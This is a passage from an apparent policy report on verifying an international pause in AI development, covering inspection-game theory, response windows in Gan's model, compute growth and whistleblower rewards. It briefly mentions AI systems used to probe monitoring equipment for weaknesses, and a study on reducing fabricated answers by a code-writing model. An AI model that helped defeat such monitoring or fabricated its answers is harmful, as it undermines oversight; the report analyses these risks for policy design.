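If the loss is 50 and half of detections lead to a response, the formula gives a required detection probability of 133%. Even a verifier that caught every violation would not deter this government, so money spent on better satellites would be wasted unless a response also became more likely or more severe.

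The same condition shows how large the loss must be for a given chance of detection. In the central estimate for a secret project, the chance of detection within three years was 47%. If half of detections led to a response, the loss would have to be at least 3.3 times the gain to deter cheating. It would have to be almost 16 times the gain under the low assumptions (a 12% chance of detection) and about 1.2 times under the high ones (89%).

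Becker also noticed that the cheapest policy may be to catch few offenders and punish them severely, because police cost more than threats. In the example, the parties could reduce the chance of punishment from 20% to 1% if they raised the loss from 400 to 9,900. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them harshly.

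Threatening a very large punishment is a poor model for an AI agreement, because a nuclear power would probably not believe the threat. Punishments also differ in how much they burden others. As Becker points out, a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives the money, whereas a prison sentence also burdens the people who pay for it. Trade sanctions are more like prison, since they hurt both sides. Losing the data centers that Plan A would place within a rival's reach would be closer to a fine, because the rival would not have to give up any trade.

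### The inspector's choice

The chance of being caught, treated as fixed so far, depends in practice on how often inspectors choose to inspect. They would rather not pay for visits that find nothing. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed arms control inspections as a game in 1962, and Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and others later applied this approach to nuclear safeguards.

In the simplest version, a host decides each month whether to cheat while a verifier decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice. Suppose an inspection always exposes a violation and lowers the verifier's payoff by 5. A violation lowers that payoff by 100 if undetected and by 50 if inspectors catch it. The host's gain and loss are 100 and 400, as before.

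| | Verifier inspects | Verifier does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Host cheats | Host −400, verifier −55 | Host +100, verifier −100 |
| Host complies | Host 0, verifier −5 | Host 0, verifier 0 |

If the verifier always inspects, the host complies. But then the verifier can save money by not inspecting, which makes cheating profitable, which makes inspection worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with specific probabilities.

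In equilibrium, each side's probability must make the other indifferent between its two options. By Becker's condition, the host gains on average from cheating if the chance of an inspection is below 20%. Inspecting costs the verifier 5 and saves it 50 if the host is cheating, so the verifier gains on average from inspecting if the chance of cheating is above 10%. The verifier therefore inspects 20% of the time, and the host cheats 10% of the time.

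Suppose the parties raise the host's loss from 400 to 900. The verifier then needs to inspect only 10% of the time to make cheating unattractive, so it halves its inspections. The host still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the verifier's costs and benefits. Inspectors now miss 90% of the violations instead of 80%, so the heavier penalty has slightly increased undetected cheating.

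Tsebelis (1990) drew this conclusion about ordinary crime, arguing that under a wide range of conditions heavier penalties do not change the amount of crime in equilibrium. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, in which changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behavior. Cheaper inspections would therefore reduce cheating as well as save money. If better technology halved the cost of an inspection, the host would cheat only 5% of the time.

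The result is disputed. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that it holds in some games of this kind but not in others. People also don't behave exactly as the theory predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play for real money at the University of Leipzig. Some could steal from one another, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points, and the penalty for being caught was either 6 or 25 points. In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. In fact, it reduced both, and theft fell more than inspection.

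*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful members of their own group. Crime usually disappeared when penalties were either heavy or barely larger than the gain from crime, while moderate penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. This kind of imitation is plausible for drivers or taxpayers, but an AI agreement would have only a few major parties, so the Leipzig experiment is probably the better guide.

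The practical danger is that governments will cut the verification budget once violations seem rare. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where they trained one AI model to write code and another to check it. Stronger penalties for bad code can give the checker less reason to check. They therefore adjusted both models' rewards during training, which reduced fabricated answers by as much as 52%. Verifiers are not language models, but their managers could likewise reward them for thorough inspections and for finding staged violations, instead of waiting for real ones.

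### Announcing the inspections first

The verifier in the example can do much better by committing in advance to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will inspect in 21% of months, chosen at random. The host's expected payoff from cheating is now 0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 400, or −5, so the host complies. The verifier spends about 1 a month on inspections and suffers no violations. Without the announcement, its expected loss was 10 a month, mostly from the harm violations caused.

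Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for inspections. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can secure compliance even when inspections sometimes produce false alarms.

The host has to believe the announcement, though. Once the host complies, the verifier is again tempted to save money by not inspecting. A treaty could remove the temptation by funding a fixed number of inspections several years ahead and letting both sides watch the lots being drawn. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats the number of inspections as fixed because member states set the IAEA's budget by agreement. With the number fixed, a heavier penalty deters cheating.

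A fixed number of inspections creates a different weakness if the host can count visits. Suppose the verifier has one inspection to use in two months. If it inspects in the first month with a probability of one in six, a host that cheats that month can expect to gain 5/6 × 100 − 1/6 × 400, or about 17. Waiting is also worth about 17 on average, because the host can cheat safely in the second month if the verifier has already used its inspection. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that a verifier who commits to such a schedule can get the host to comply as long as any inspections remain, but the host is no longer deterred after the last one. The verifier could avoid this by deciding at random each month whether to inspect, with no limit on the yearly total, but it would need a reserve fund for years with many visits.

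Verifiers can often design a good inspection schedule without knowing the host's gains and losses. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a nuclear storage site that inspectors check completely at the end of each year and visit one other time, after the first, second or third quarter. If the extra visit always came at midyear, a violation could go unnoticed for six months. Picking the date at random, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, lowers this to an average of five and a half months, whenever the host begins. The host will comply if its loss from being caught exceeds what it would gain from five and a half months of cheating. If the loss is smaller, the same schedule is still the best available.

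### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have long asked whether a higher chance of punishment deters more crime than a heavier punishment. In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of being caught deters people who are indifferent to risk as much as doubling the total penalty (the lost gain plus the further loss). But Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes in American states, in which both mattered and the chance of conviction usually mattered more. He inferred that offenders, on balance, like taking risks, because someone who enjoys a gamble is deterred less by a heavy but unlikely penalty.

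Later evidence about severity is mixed. Rauhut and Junker cite a 2003 review by Doob and Webster that found no consistent effect of longer sentences, and several other studies that did. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) offers a possible explanation based on the inspection game, which is that police and prosecutors may relax when penalties rise.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to governments. The statistics come from many individuals facing courts that punish people routinely, whereas only a few governments would ever decide whether to violate an AI agreement. Nobody has shown that governments enjoy risk as Becker's offenders seemed to, and a cautious government might fear a severe penalty more than a likely one. Past arms control violations don't settle the question either. Iraq built its nuclear program when inspectors had little chance of finding it, but we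 have no comparable case in which it faced the same penalty and a high chance of detection.

Becker's "certainty" means the chance of conviction, not just of discovery. The closest equivalent for a treaty is the chance that a violation is both detected and answered. If the criminological finding carries over to treaties, it supports dependable responses as much as better monitoring.

A more direct reason to prefer certain detection to severe punishment in an AI agreement is that great powers can increase inspections by agreeing to them and paying for them, but they can't easily make an enormous threat believable.

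### What the formula leaves out

The chance of detection deters leaders only if they know about it. Suppose the true chance of finding a secret project within three years is 47%, but a leader's security service, which has an incentive to overstate how well it keeps secrets, estimates 12%. With a gain of 100, a loss of 400 and a certain response, the true risk is more than twice what deterrence requires, yet the leader will go ahead with the project.

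Secret sources of intelligence make a government more likely to catch a violation, but they do not deter a rival that is unaware of them. If an agency reveals that it has penetrated a rival's computer networks, for example, the rival can shut it out. A government that wants to deter cheating therefore has to rely mainly on sources it is willing to reveal.

Cheating is harder to deter when the prize is enormous. A government might believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others. If the gain were 1,000 instead of 100 and the loss remained 400, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 71%. With a gain of 10,000, it would have to exceed 96%. In both cases, even certain detection would not be enough if only half of detected violations were punished. Other countries might also be unable to punish a country that had already won a decisive advantage.

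However, the gain in the formula should be the prize multiplied by the chance that an undetected project would win it. If a hidden project had a 10% chance of success, a prize of 1,000 would be worth only 100, and the required chance of punishment would fall back to 20%. Limiting the number of chips a state can hide lowers the project's chance of success, so it helps deter cheating as well as slow it down. Leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence will also value the prize less.

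A government that suspects its rival is already cheating may start a secret project partly as insurance. Suppose it would lose 500 if its rival cheated successfully while it complied, and an undetected project of its own would prevent that loss. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is cheating, the project is worth another 100 to it, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 20% to 33%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance, the figure rises to 47%.

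In Gan's model, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race even when there is enough monitoring to support cooperation, because neither gains by pausing while the other races. Each country's suspicion that the other will race can therefore be self-fulfilling.

Avenhaus and Krieger write that outsiders can often estimate another government's gains and losses only very roughly or not at all. They also object to setting a single detection probability to deter every country, because countries' incentives differ. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that IAEA administrators who tried to set one were seeking "a technical solution of a political problem".

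### Deterrence and assurance

Deterring a violation is different from being assured that none has occurred. A 40% chance of detection may be enough to deter a government, but if it cheats anyway, it will escape detection 60% of the time. At the 32% threshold in Gan's model, a secret advance would go undetected about two times in three.

For assurance, a clean result has to reduce suspicion far enough. If a government starts with a 20% suspicion of a secret project, a clean year from verifiers with a 40% chance of detection lowers it only to 13%. To reach 1%, it needs a much better search. If false alarms are rare, the earlier formula for a clean result gives a required detection probability of

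1 − (odds it would accept / odds before the search)

| Suspicion before the search | Detection probability needed to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

These figures don't depend on the rival's gains and losses. Outsiders find a rival's motives hard to judge, and a government would have to judge them to argue that its starting suspicion should be low because the rival has too much to lose by cheating.

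Verification costs less if a moderate chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. In Huber's plan for finding nuclear warheads in orbit, 17 inspector satellites that follow their targets could check a random tenth of the Starlink network in five years. This would give a 37% chance of catching a state that had hidden five warheads. That would be enough to deter the state if punishment were certain and the loss from being caught were at least 1.7 times the gain from cheating undetected. Checking every satellite would take 69 inspectors and give a 90% chance of finding even a single warhead.

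The IAEA's target of about a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material is also much higher than deterrence usually requires. If other countries responded to every detection, that chance would deter a state whose loss from being caught was only a little over a ninth of its gain from cheating undetected. The agency's official purpose is to deter diversion through the risk of early detection, but such a high target makes more sense if other countries also want to be confident that no material is missing.

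Parties that can't search that thoroughly could instead become more confident over time that no one is cheating. If verifiers had an independent 40% chance of detecting a violation each year, it would take seven years without a detection to lower a 20% suspicion of cheating to below 1%. By then, at the pace estimated earlier, a hidden project with 1.5 million H100e could have done the research that a leading company would have needed to do in its last year before reaching superintelligence.

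## How quickly must a violation be found?

The other parties must find and answer a violation before the violator gains a decisive advantage. The time they have to do this is the response window. If a cheater needs six years to gain that advantage, discovering the violation in the seventh year is too late to prevent it. A detection probability is therefore useful only if it covers the response window.

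### Deadlines in nuclear inspections

The IAEA bases its deadlines on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary facilities, tested the process and made the rest of the weapon. The IAEA's standard goals for detecting a sudden diversion roughly follow these times:

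| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. The agency may accept longer intervals in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

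The goal for plutonium metal looks rather lax. A state that removed metal just after a monthly visit could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. If it removed the metal at a random moment, the inspectors would return within ten days only about one time in three. Even if they did, other governments might have very little time to respond.

Nobody can draw up such a table for AI from laboratory measurements, because the response window depends on how far ahead each side is, how fast it can do research and how much compute it has. Gan built a model that calculates the window from assumptions about all three.

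### How a lead becomes a response window

In the model, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it secretly resumes its normal research program while the leader stays paused, it needs about 12 months to catch up.

The extra time comes from the way the follower makes progress. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. As the follower gets closer, there is less left to learn, and it has to rely on its own slower research. If that research goes at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

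ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the start. With δ at 13% and u at 3.9, the formula gives about 12 months.

The 12 months are an input to the model. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, then worked out how strong diffusion would have to be to produce them.

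If the leader needs time to restart its own research, Gan subtracts that time from the catch-up time. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a leader that took two months to restart would have to discover the violation within ten months. The main example assumes that restarting takes no time, so the window, w, is the full 12 months.

### The four payoffs

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control. The two share control equally unless one of them gets ahead without an answer from the other. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. These assumptions give four payoffs:

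| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

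Monitoring can change this only if a country that discovers a violation would rather restart its own research than stay paused. Restarting wins back half of the control. That half is worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 in development costs and raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which lowers the expected value of surviving by 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the combined loss of 0.8, so restarting is worthwhile.

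Even quick detection may not deter a violation if a race is dangerous enough. With the other numbers unchanged, a country that saw more than a 53% chance of catastrophe in a race would rather let its rival get ahead, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to fear detection. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With these risks, the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

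### Enough monitoring to deter, but not too much to pay for

Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce if a country were cheating. If findings come at random, the chance of none in w months is e^(−mw), so the chance of discovering the violation in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

A cheater gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. To deter cheating, the average of the two must be no higher than the 2.5 from complying:

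e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This requires e^(−mw) to be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so the detection probability must be at least 32%. The deterrence condition in the previous section gives the same figure, since a successful cheater gains 0.7 and an unsuccessful one loses 1.5.

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ 0.383/w. For a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. Monitoring this slow can still deter cheating because a cheater caught in time loses about twice as much as a successful one gains, so about a one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough. If a country cheated anyway, its breakout would succeed 68% of the time.

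The countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Each loses 27 × m to monitoring and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, each country loses 0.86 to the monitoring needed for deterrence, so it is still better off than in a race.

In this example, the countries can afford enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not enough to be confident of catching it. The most monitoring they would pay for gives only a 49% chance of detection within 12 months. Reducing a cheater's chance of success to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperating.

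The two limits also determine the shortest window, w, in which cooperation can work. Deterrence requires at least 0.383/w findings a month, and the countries will pay for at most 0.056, so w must be at least 6.89 months.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Quadrupling the compute used for research doubles its speed, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore catches up faster, even though it starts equally far behind.

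| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Average wait for a finding (months) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than cooperation is worth, so both countries would prefer to race. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" as long as neither country gains by cheating or by refusing to take part.

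A fixed deadline for detection would not account for this change. Suppose the parties decide at the start that verifiers must find any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and verifiers find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

The agreement lasts longer if monitoring is cheaper. At half the cost, cooperation is supportable until month 31.8. Cooperation may continue after that, but the model no longer applies, because the pause will end in about four months, before a new violator could catch up. At twice the cost, cooperation is impossible from the start.

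The countries can also extend the agreement by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting each other check. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during a full 36-month pause by 32%. Applying that reduction to the 10% risk in the example raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both sides are willing to pay more for monitoring, and the shortest workable window falls to 5.4 months. Cooperation can then last until month 25.5. The longer agreement is still worthwhile if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

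### How robust are the dates?

Gan reports how the last workable month changes with several other assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| An unrestricted AI takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
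| A leader that cheats also advances faster as compute grows, and a year's normal progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

The last row matters because the United States and China may become more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such rivals could start only if monitoring were much cheaper, for example half the assumed cost.

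The payoffs are the weakest inputs because, as Gan acknowledges, the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the same formulas would require a 54% chance of detection, and cooperation would end at about month 12.

The model assumes that every finding is true and public. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false finding restarts the race while both countries are complying. Cooperation is then worth only 2.35. By a rough calculation, the required detection probability rises to 39%, and the last workable month comes earlier, at about month 8. The risk of false alarms therefore shortens an agreement even if none occurs, because countries expect to gain less by complying.

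Assuming a constant rate of findings is also optimistic, because it leaves out common-cause failure. If a cheater's security had a 30% chance of defeating every channel, detection would have to be 45% likely in the remaining cases to bring the average up to 32%. The countries would need almost 60% more monitoring, and cooperation would end at about month 4.

In the model, the cost of monitoring includes only the resources spent on it. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. If this risk raised the cost of monitoring by three quarters, the two countries could not reach an agreement. On the other hand, the cost might not rise in proportion to the rate of findings. A power meter in a declared data center costs about the same whether its operators check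 the readings once a year or every second.

The model's assumption that being overtaken is a decisive loss is also doubtful, even if its numbers are right. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. This is because the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's, and the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead. Overtaking the leader would therefore not be decisive if only finishing first mattered, though it might be if a temporary lead were enough to, for example, launch a crippling cyberattack.

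So the dates are sensitive to the model's assumptions, and negotiators should not plan around month 18.9. The finding that the window shrinks is much more robust. In every variation Gan tested, a country that had any time to respond at first had less after two years. The window shrinks because compute grows, so it would stay at 12 months if the agreement also froze the amount of compute. The conclusion that deterrence needs much less than certain detection also holds under these changes, though the 32% figure could easily be too low.

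### Could days be too slow?

Plan A would let the world's compute keep growing for a decade while limiting how companies use it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson warns that, as a result, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, could be far faster than without the deal. The "dry tinder" is the extra compute, which a cheater could switch from permitted work to forbidden research. Algorithms that companies have published but are not allowed to use would add to the danger.

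Davidson estimates that total compute in the Plan A scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If detection took several days, the explosion might finish first, or the cheater might copy its new models and algorithms elsewhere before anyone could destroy its data centers.

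These figures seem to contradict Gan's window of several months, but the two arguments are closely related. Gan also gives a formula for two equal rivals, which can show how long a secret program would need for work that normally takes 18 months:

| Growth in compute since the pause began | Gan's formula | Davidson's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 1 year |
| 100-fold | 3 months | 2 weeks |
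| 10,000-fold | 10 days | 14 hours |

The figures in both columns fall from more than ten months to days or less. Gan starts with a longer period and assumes that a tenfold increase in compute makes research only about three times as fast, rather than five. But most of the apparent disagreement comes from looking at different stages, since Gan considers a pause of three years and Davidson considers up to ten.

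The shortest estimates are probably too low. Some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available, and researchers have to see the results of one experiment before designing the next. Nobody has tested whether the relationship between compute and research speed holds across a 10,000-fold increase. But even if the true time in 2040 were ten times Davidson's estimate, it would be only six days, and monthly inspections would be almost useless.

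In Gan's example, the average wait for a finding can be at most 2.6 times the window. A two-week window would allow an average wait of about five weeks, and a 14-hour window would allow one of about a day and a half. These limits apply only if a finding within the window still leaves time to respond. If shutting down the cheater's data centers took two days, no finding could come soon enough to stop a 14-hour breakout.

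### Faster sensors and slower governments

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that if government auditors came once a month, a company could cheat for a month between visits. Under Plan A's total research transparency, data centers would publish logs in real time for rival companies, foreign governments and independent experts to read. Kokotajlo expects that someone would then notice dangerous work about as fast as anyone could. A small group of auditors might also accept a false explanation, for example that a company training a more powerful system is only doing safety research. A rival company would have the expertise and the motive to object.

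Public logs would help a great deal if they were accurate, but a cheater would try to falsify them. Davidson fears that the cheater could use millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. The suggested remedy is to build AI systems that refuse such work. That would be hard because engineers need the same kind of help to find and repair the weaknesses.

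Instruments may be fast enough even for a short window. Kimpson's monitor usually detected hidden training on a chip within seconds. Governments are much slower. The United States took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test near Novaya Zemlya, and inspectors reached Kumchang-ri nine months after the first press report. Either delay would take up much of a 12-month window, and both are far longer than two weeks.

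The parties could save time by agreeing before a crisis what evidence justifies a temporary shutdown. In Plan A, each side's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep running, so either government could stop the other's chips by withholding its messages. Davidson points out that a cheater might have secretly disabled this mechanism, and doubts that governments would use it even if it worked.

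A short window also makes false alarms more dangerous. A verifier with a year to respond can ask for an explanation, investigate and send inspectors before accusing anyone. If it has only two weeks, it may have to shut down a data center after the first or second alarm, when the suspect is still probably innocent.

### Different deadlines for declared and hidden compute

A secret data center has far less compute than the declared ones, so the verifier has longer to find it. By the earlier estimate, even a secret project with 2.8 million H100e would need about four years to do one year of a leading company's research. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can therefore be useful against such projects, even though they may take years to discover anything. They would be far too slow if a country suddenly misused its declared data centers, where only continuous monitoring could give enough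 warning.

Kokotajlo argues that people who expect a small secret project to reach superintelligence quickly should be even more worried about a world without an agreement, because companies with much more compute would get there sooner. This is a good argument for trying to reach an agreement, but it does not change how quickly the verifier must find a violation.

Davidson would prefer to begin by freezing the amount of compute and letting algorithms improve slowly. The window for responding to misuse of declared data centers would then shrink more slowly. *Additional research for Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project, suggests exploring a similar version of the plan and says it would be easier to enforce. But better algorithms would also reach hidden projects, leaving the parties less time to find a secret data center.

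## Are companies easier to deter than states?

Companies are usually easier to deter than states, mainly because they are easier to punish. Courts can fine a company, demand its records and imprison its managers. Its staff can also find another employer. A state, however, controls its own courts and can silence informants.

| | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Profit, market share, perhaps control of very powerful AI | Economic gains and military power |
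| Detection | Courts and regulators can demand records and search buildings | Other governments need agreed inspections or their own intelligence |
| Punishment | Fines, loss of licenses, prison for managers | Sanctions, loss of access to chips, the end of the agreement |
| Control over witnesses | Can dismiss or sue them | Can imprison them, keep them from leaving or threaten their families |

The difference in gain is the least certain of these differences. A company whose leaders expect to build superintelligence may expect to gain almost as much as a government does, and a company close to bankruptcy has little to lose.

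Investigators have legal powers over companies that nobody has over a foreign government. No American court could make the Chinese government hand over its purchase records, for example, but in December 2026 the US Justice Department served Nvidia with subpoenas about illegal chip exports, according to *DOJ serves Nvidia subpoenas related to alleged Chinese spy's data center company* (McGreevy, Gibson and Spunt, 2026). The subpoenas concern Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and a source said Nvidia itself was not the target.

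Companies also have less control over witnesses than states do. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of AI development. Some of them might be willing to report a violation. Researchers have more to fear from a government, even if they live abroad. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on China that the Communist Party had tempted or coerced AI researchers into going to China, partly through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring people it wants back from other countries.

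### How much corporate wrongdoing comes to light?

Even with these advantages, investigators miss a great deal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

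The same three economists later estimated how much fraud goes unreported, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined those companies much more closely.

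The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Suppose investigators expose fraud at 9% of the former clients and 3% of the others. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches only one fraud in three.

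The estimate from the real data was also 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The assumption of equal dishonesty is fairly well supported, since Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies either before the scandal or in 2004–2006. The assumption that every fraud was exposed is less plausible. If some frauds stayed hidden even then, the true detection rate is below 33%.

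Price-fixing cartels are a closer analogy to a secret AI project because their members have to keep up the deception for years. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) surveys studies from the United States, the European Union and Spain, most of which put the yearly chance of detection between 10% and 23%, and gives a higher estimate of 18% to 31% for Peru. A yearly chance of 10% to 23% means a 27% to 54% chance of detection over three years. This range includes the earlier central estimate of 47% for a large secret state project, so there is little reason to assume that companies get caught more often than states.

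Most of these estimates come from how long convicted cartels lasted. If cartels last six years on average, about one in six ends each year. But Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out that a cartel can end because its members disagree, as well as because it is caught. They estimate a 17% yearly chance that a cartel collapses, gets caught or both. If the yearly chance of collapse were 10%, a cartel that had not collapsed would have only about an 8% chance of being caught, since 0.90 × 0.92 is 0.83. The data cannot separate collapse from detection, so the widely quoted figure of about 15% a year is an upper limit on the chance of detection.

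Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg?*, used a different method, taken from ecology. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then checking how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Ormosi applied this method to companies that authorities caught repeatedly, and estimated a detection rate of 10% to 20% in the European Union. An AI verifier could try it with two teams of investigators. If one team found 40 smuggling operations, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. But if both teams relied on the same newspapers, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

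Enforcement can deter strongly even when detection rates are low. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi estimate in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* that competition law prevents about two thirds of the harm that cartels would otherwise do, and at least half on conservative assumptions. The figure is rough because they inferred what companies would do without such laws from cartels that were once legal. Still, it supports the earlier conclusion that even a moderate chance of detection can deter violators.

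### Paying whistleblowers

The evidence that whistleblower rewards work is fairly good. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company is overbilling the government can sue on the government's behalf. The government can recover up to three times the amount of the false claims, and the whistleblower usually receives 15% to 30% of the recovery.

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) studied four groups of whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. For each group, it compared spending on the disputed treatments with spending on similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect. The companies paid $1.9 billion in settlements, but spending fell by about $18.9 billion over five years. The whole system of whistleblower lawsuits cost the federal government less than $108.5 million in 2018. The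 lawsuits studied were among the largest successful cases, so an average lawsuit probably achieves less.

Rewards may also discourage fraud before anyone reports it. Berger and Lee studied the SEC's reward program using a score that estimates the risk of fraud from a company's accounts. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that the score fell by up to 22% once the program began among companies that had not previously faced state whistleblower laws. A lower score is only indirect evidence of less fraud, though.

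Neither program would transfer directly to an AI agreement, because both pay a share of the money recovered. A company that exceeds a training limit has not necessarily stolen any money. If the fine were $1 million, a 30% share would be $300,000, which is less than some senior AI researchers earn in a year. A researcher who reported a violation might also lose any chance of working in the industry again. Leder-Luis notes that whistleblowers under the False Claims Act receive nothing for the future fraud they deter. The gap between the reward and the value of deterrence would be much larger for an AI agreement, so a fixed reward of several million dollars would make more sense, perhaps paid from a fund that all parties support.

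Such rewards would probably work much better against companies than against states. An engineer at an American company could collect the money without leaving the country. An engineer on a secret government project would have to escape, perhaps with a family, and then trust a foreign government to pay.

### Leniency for the first to confess

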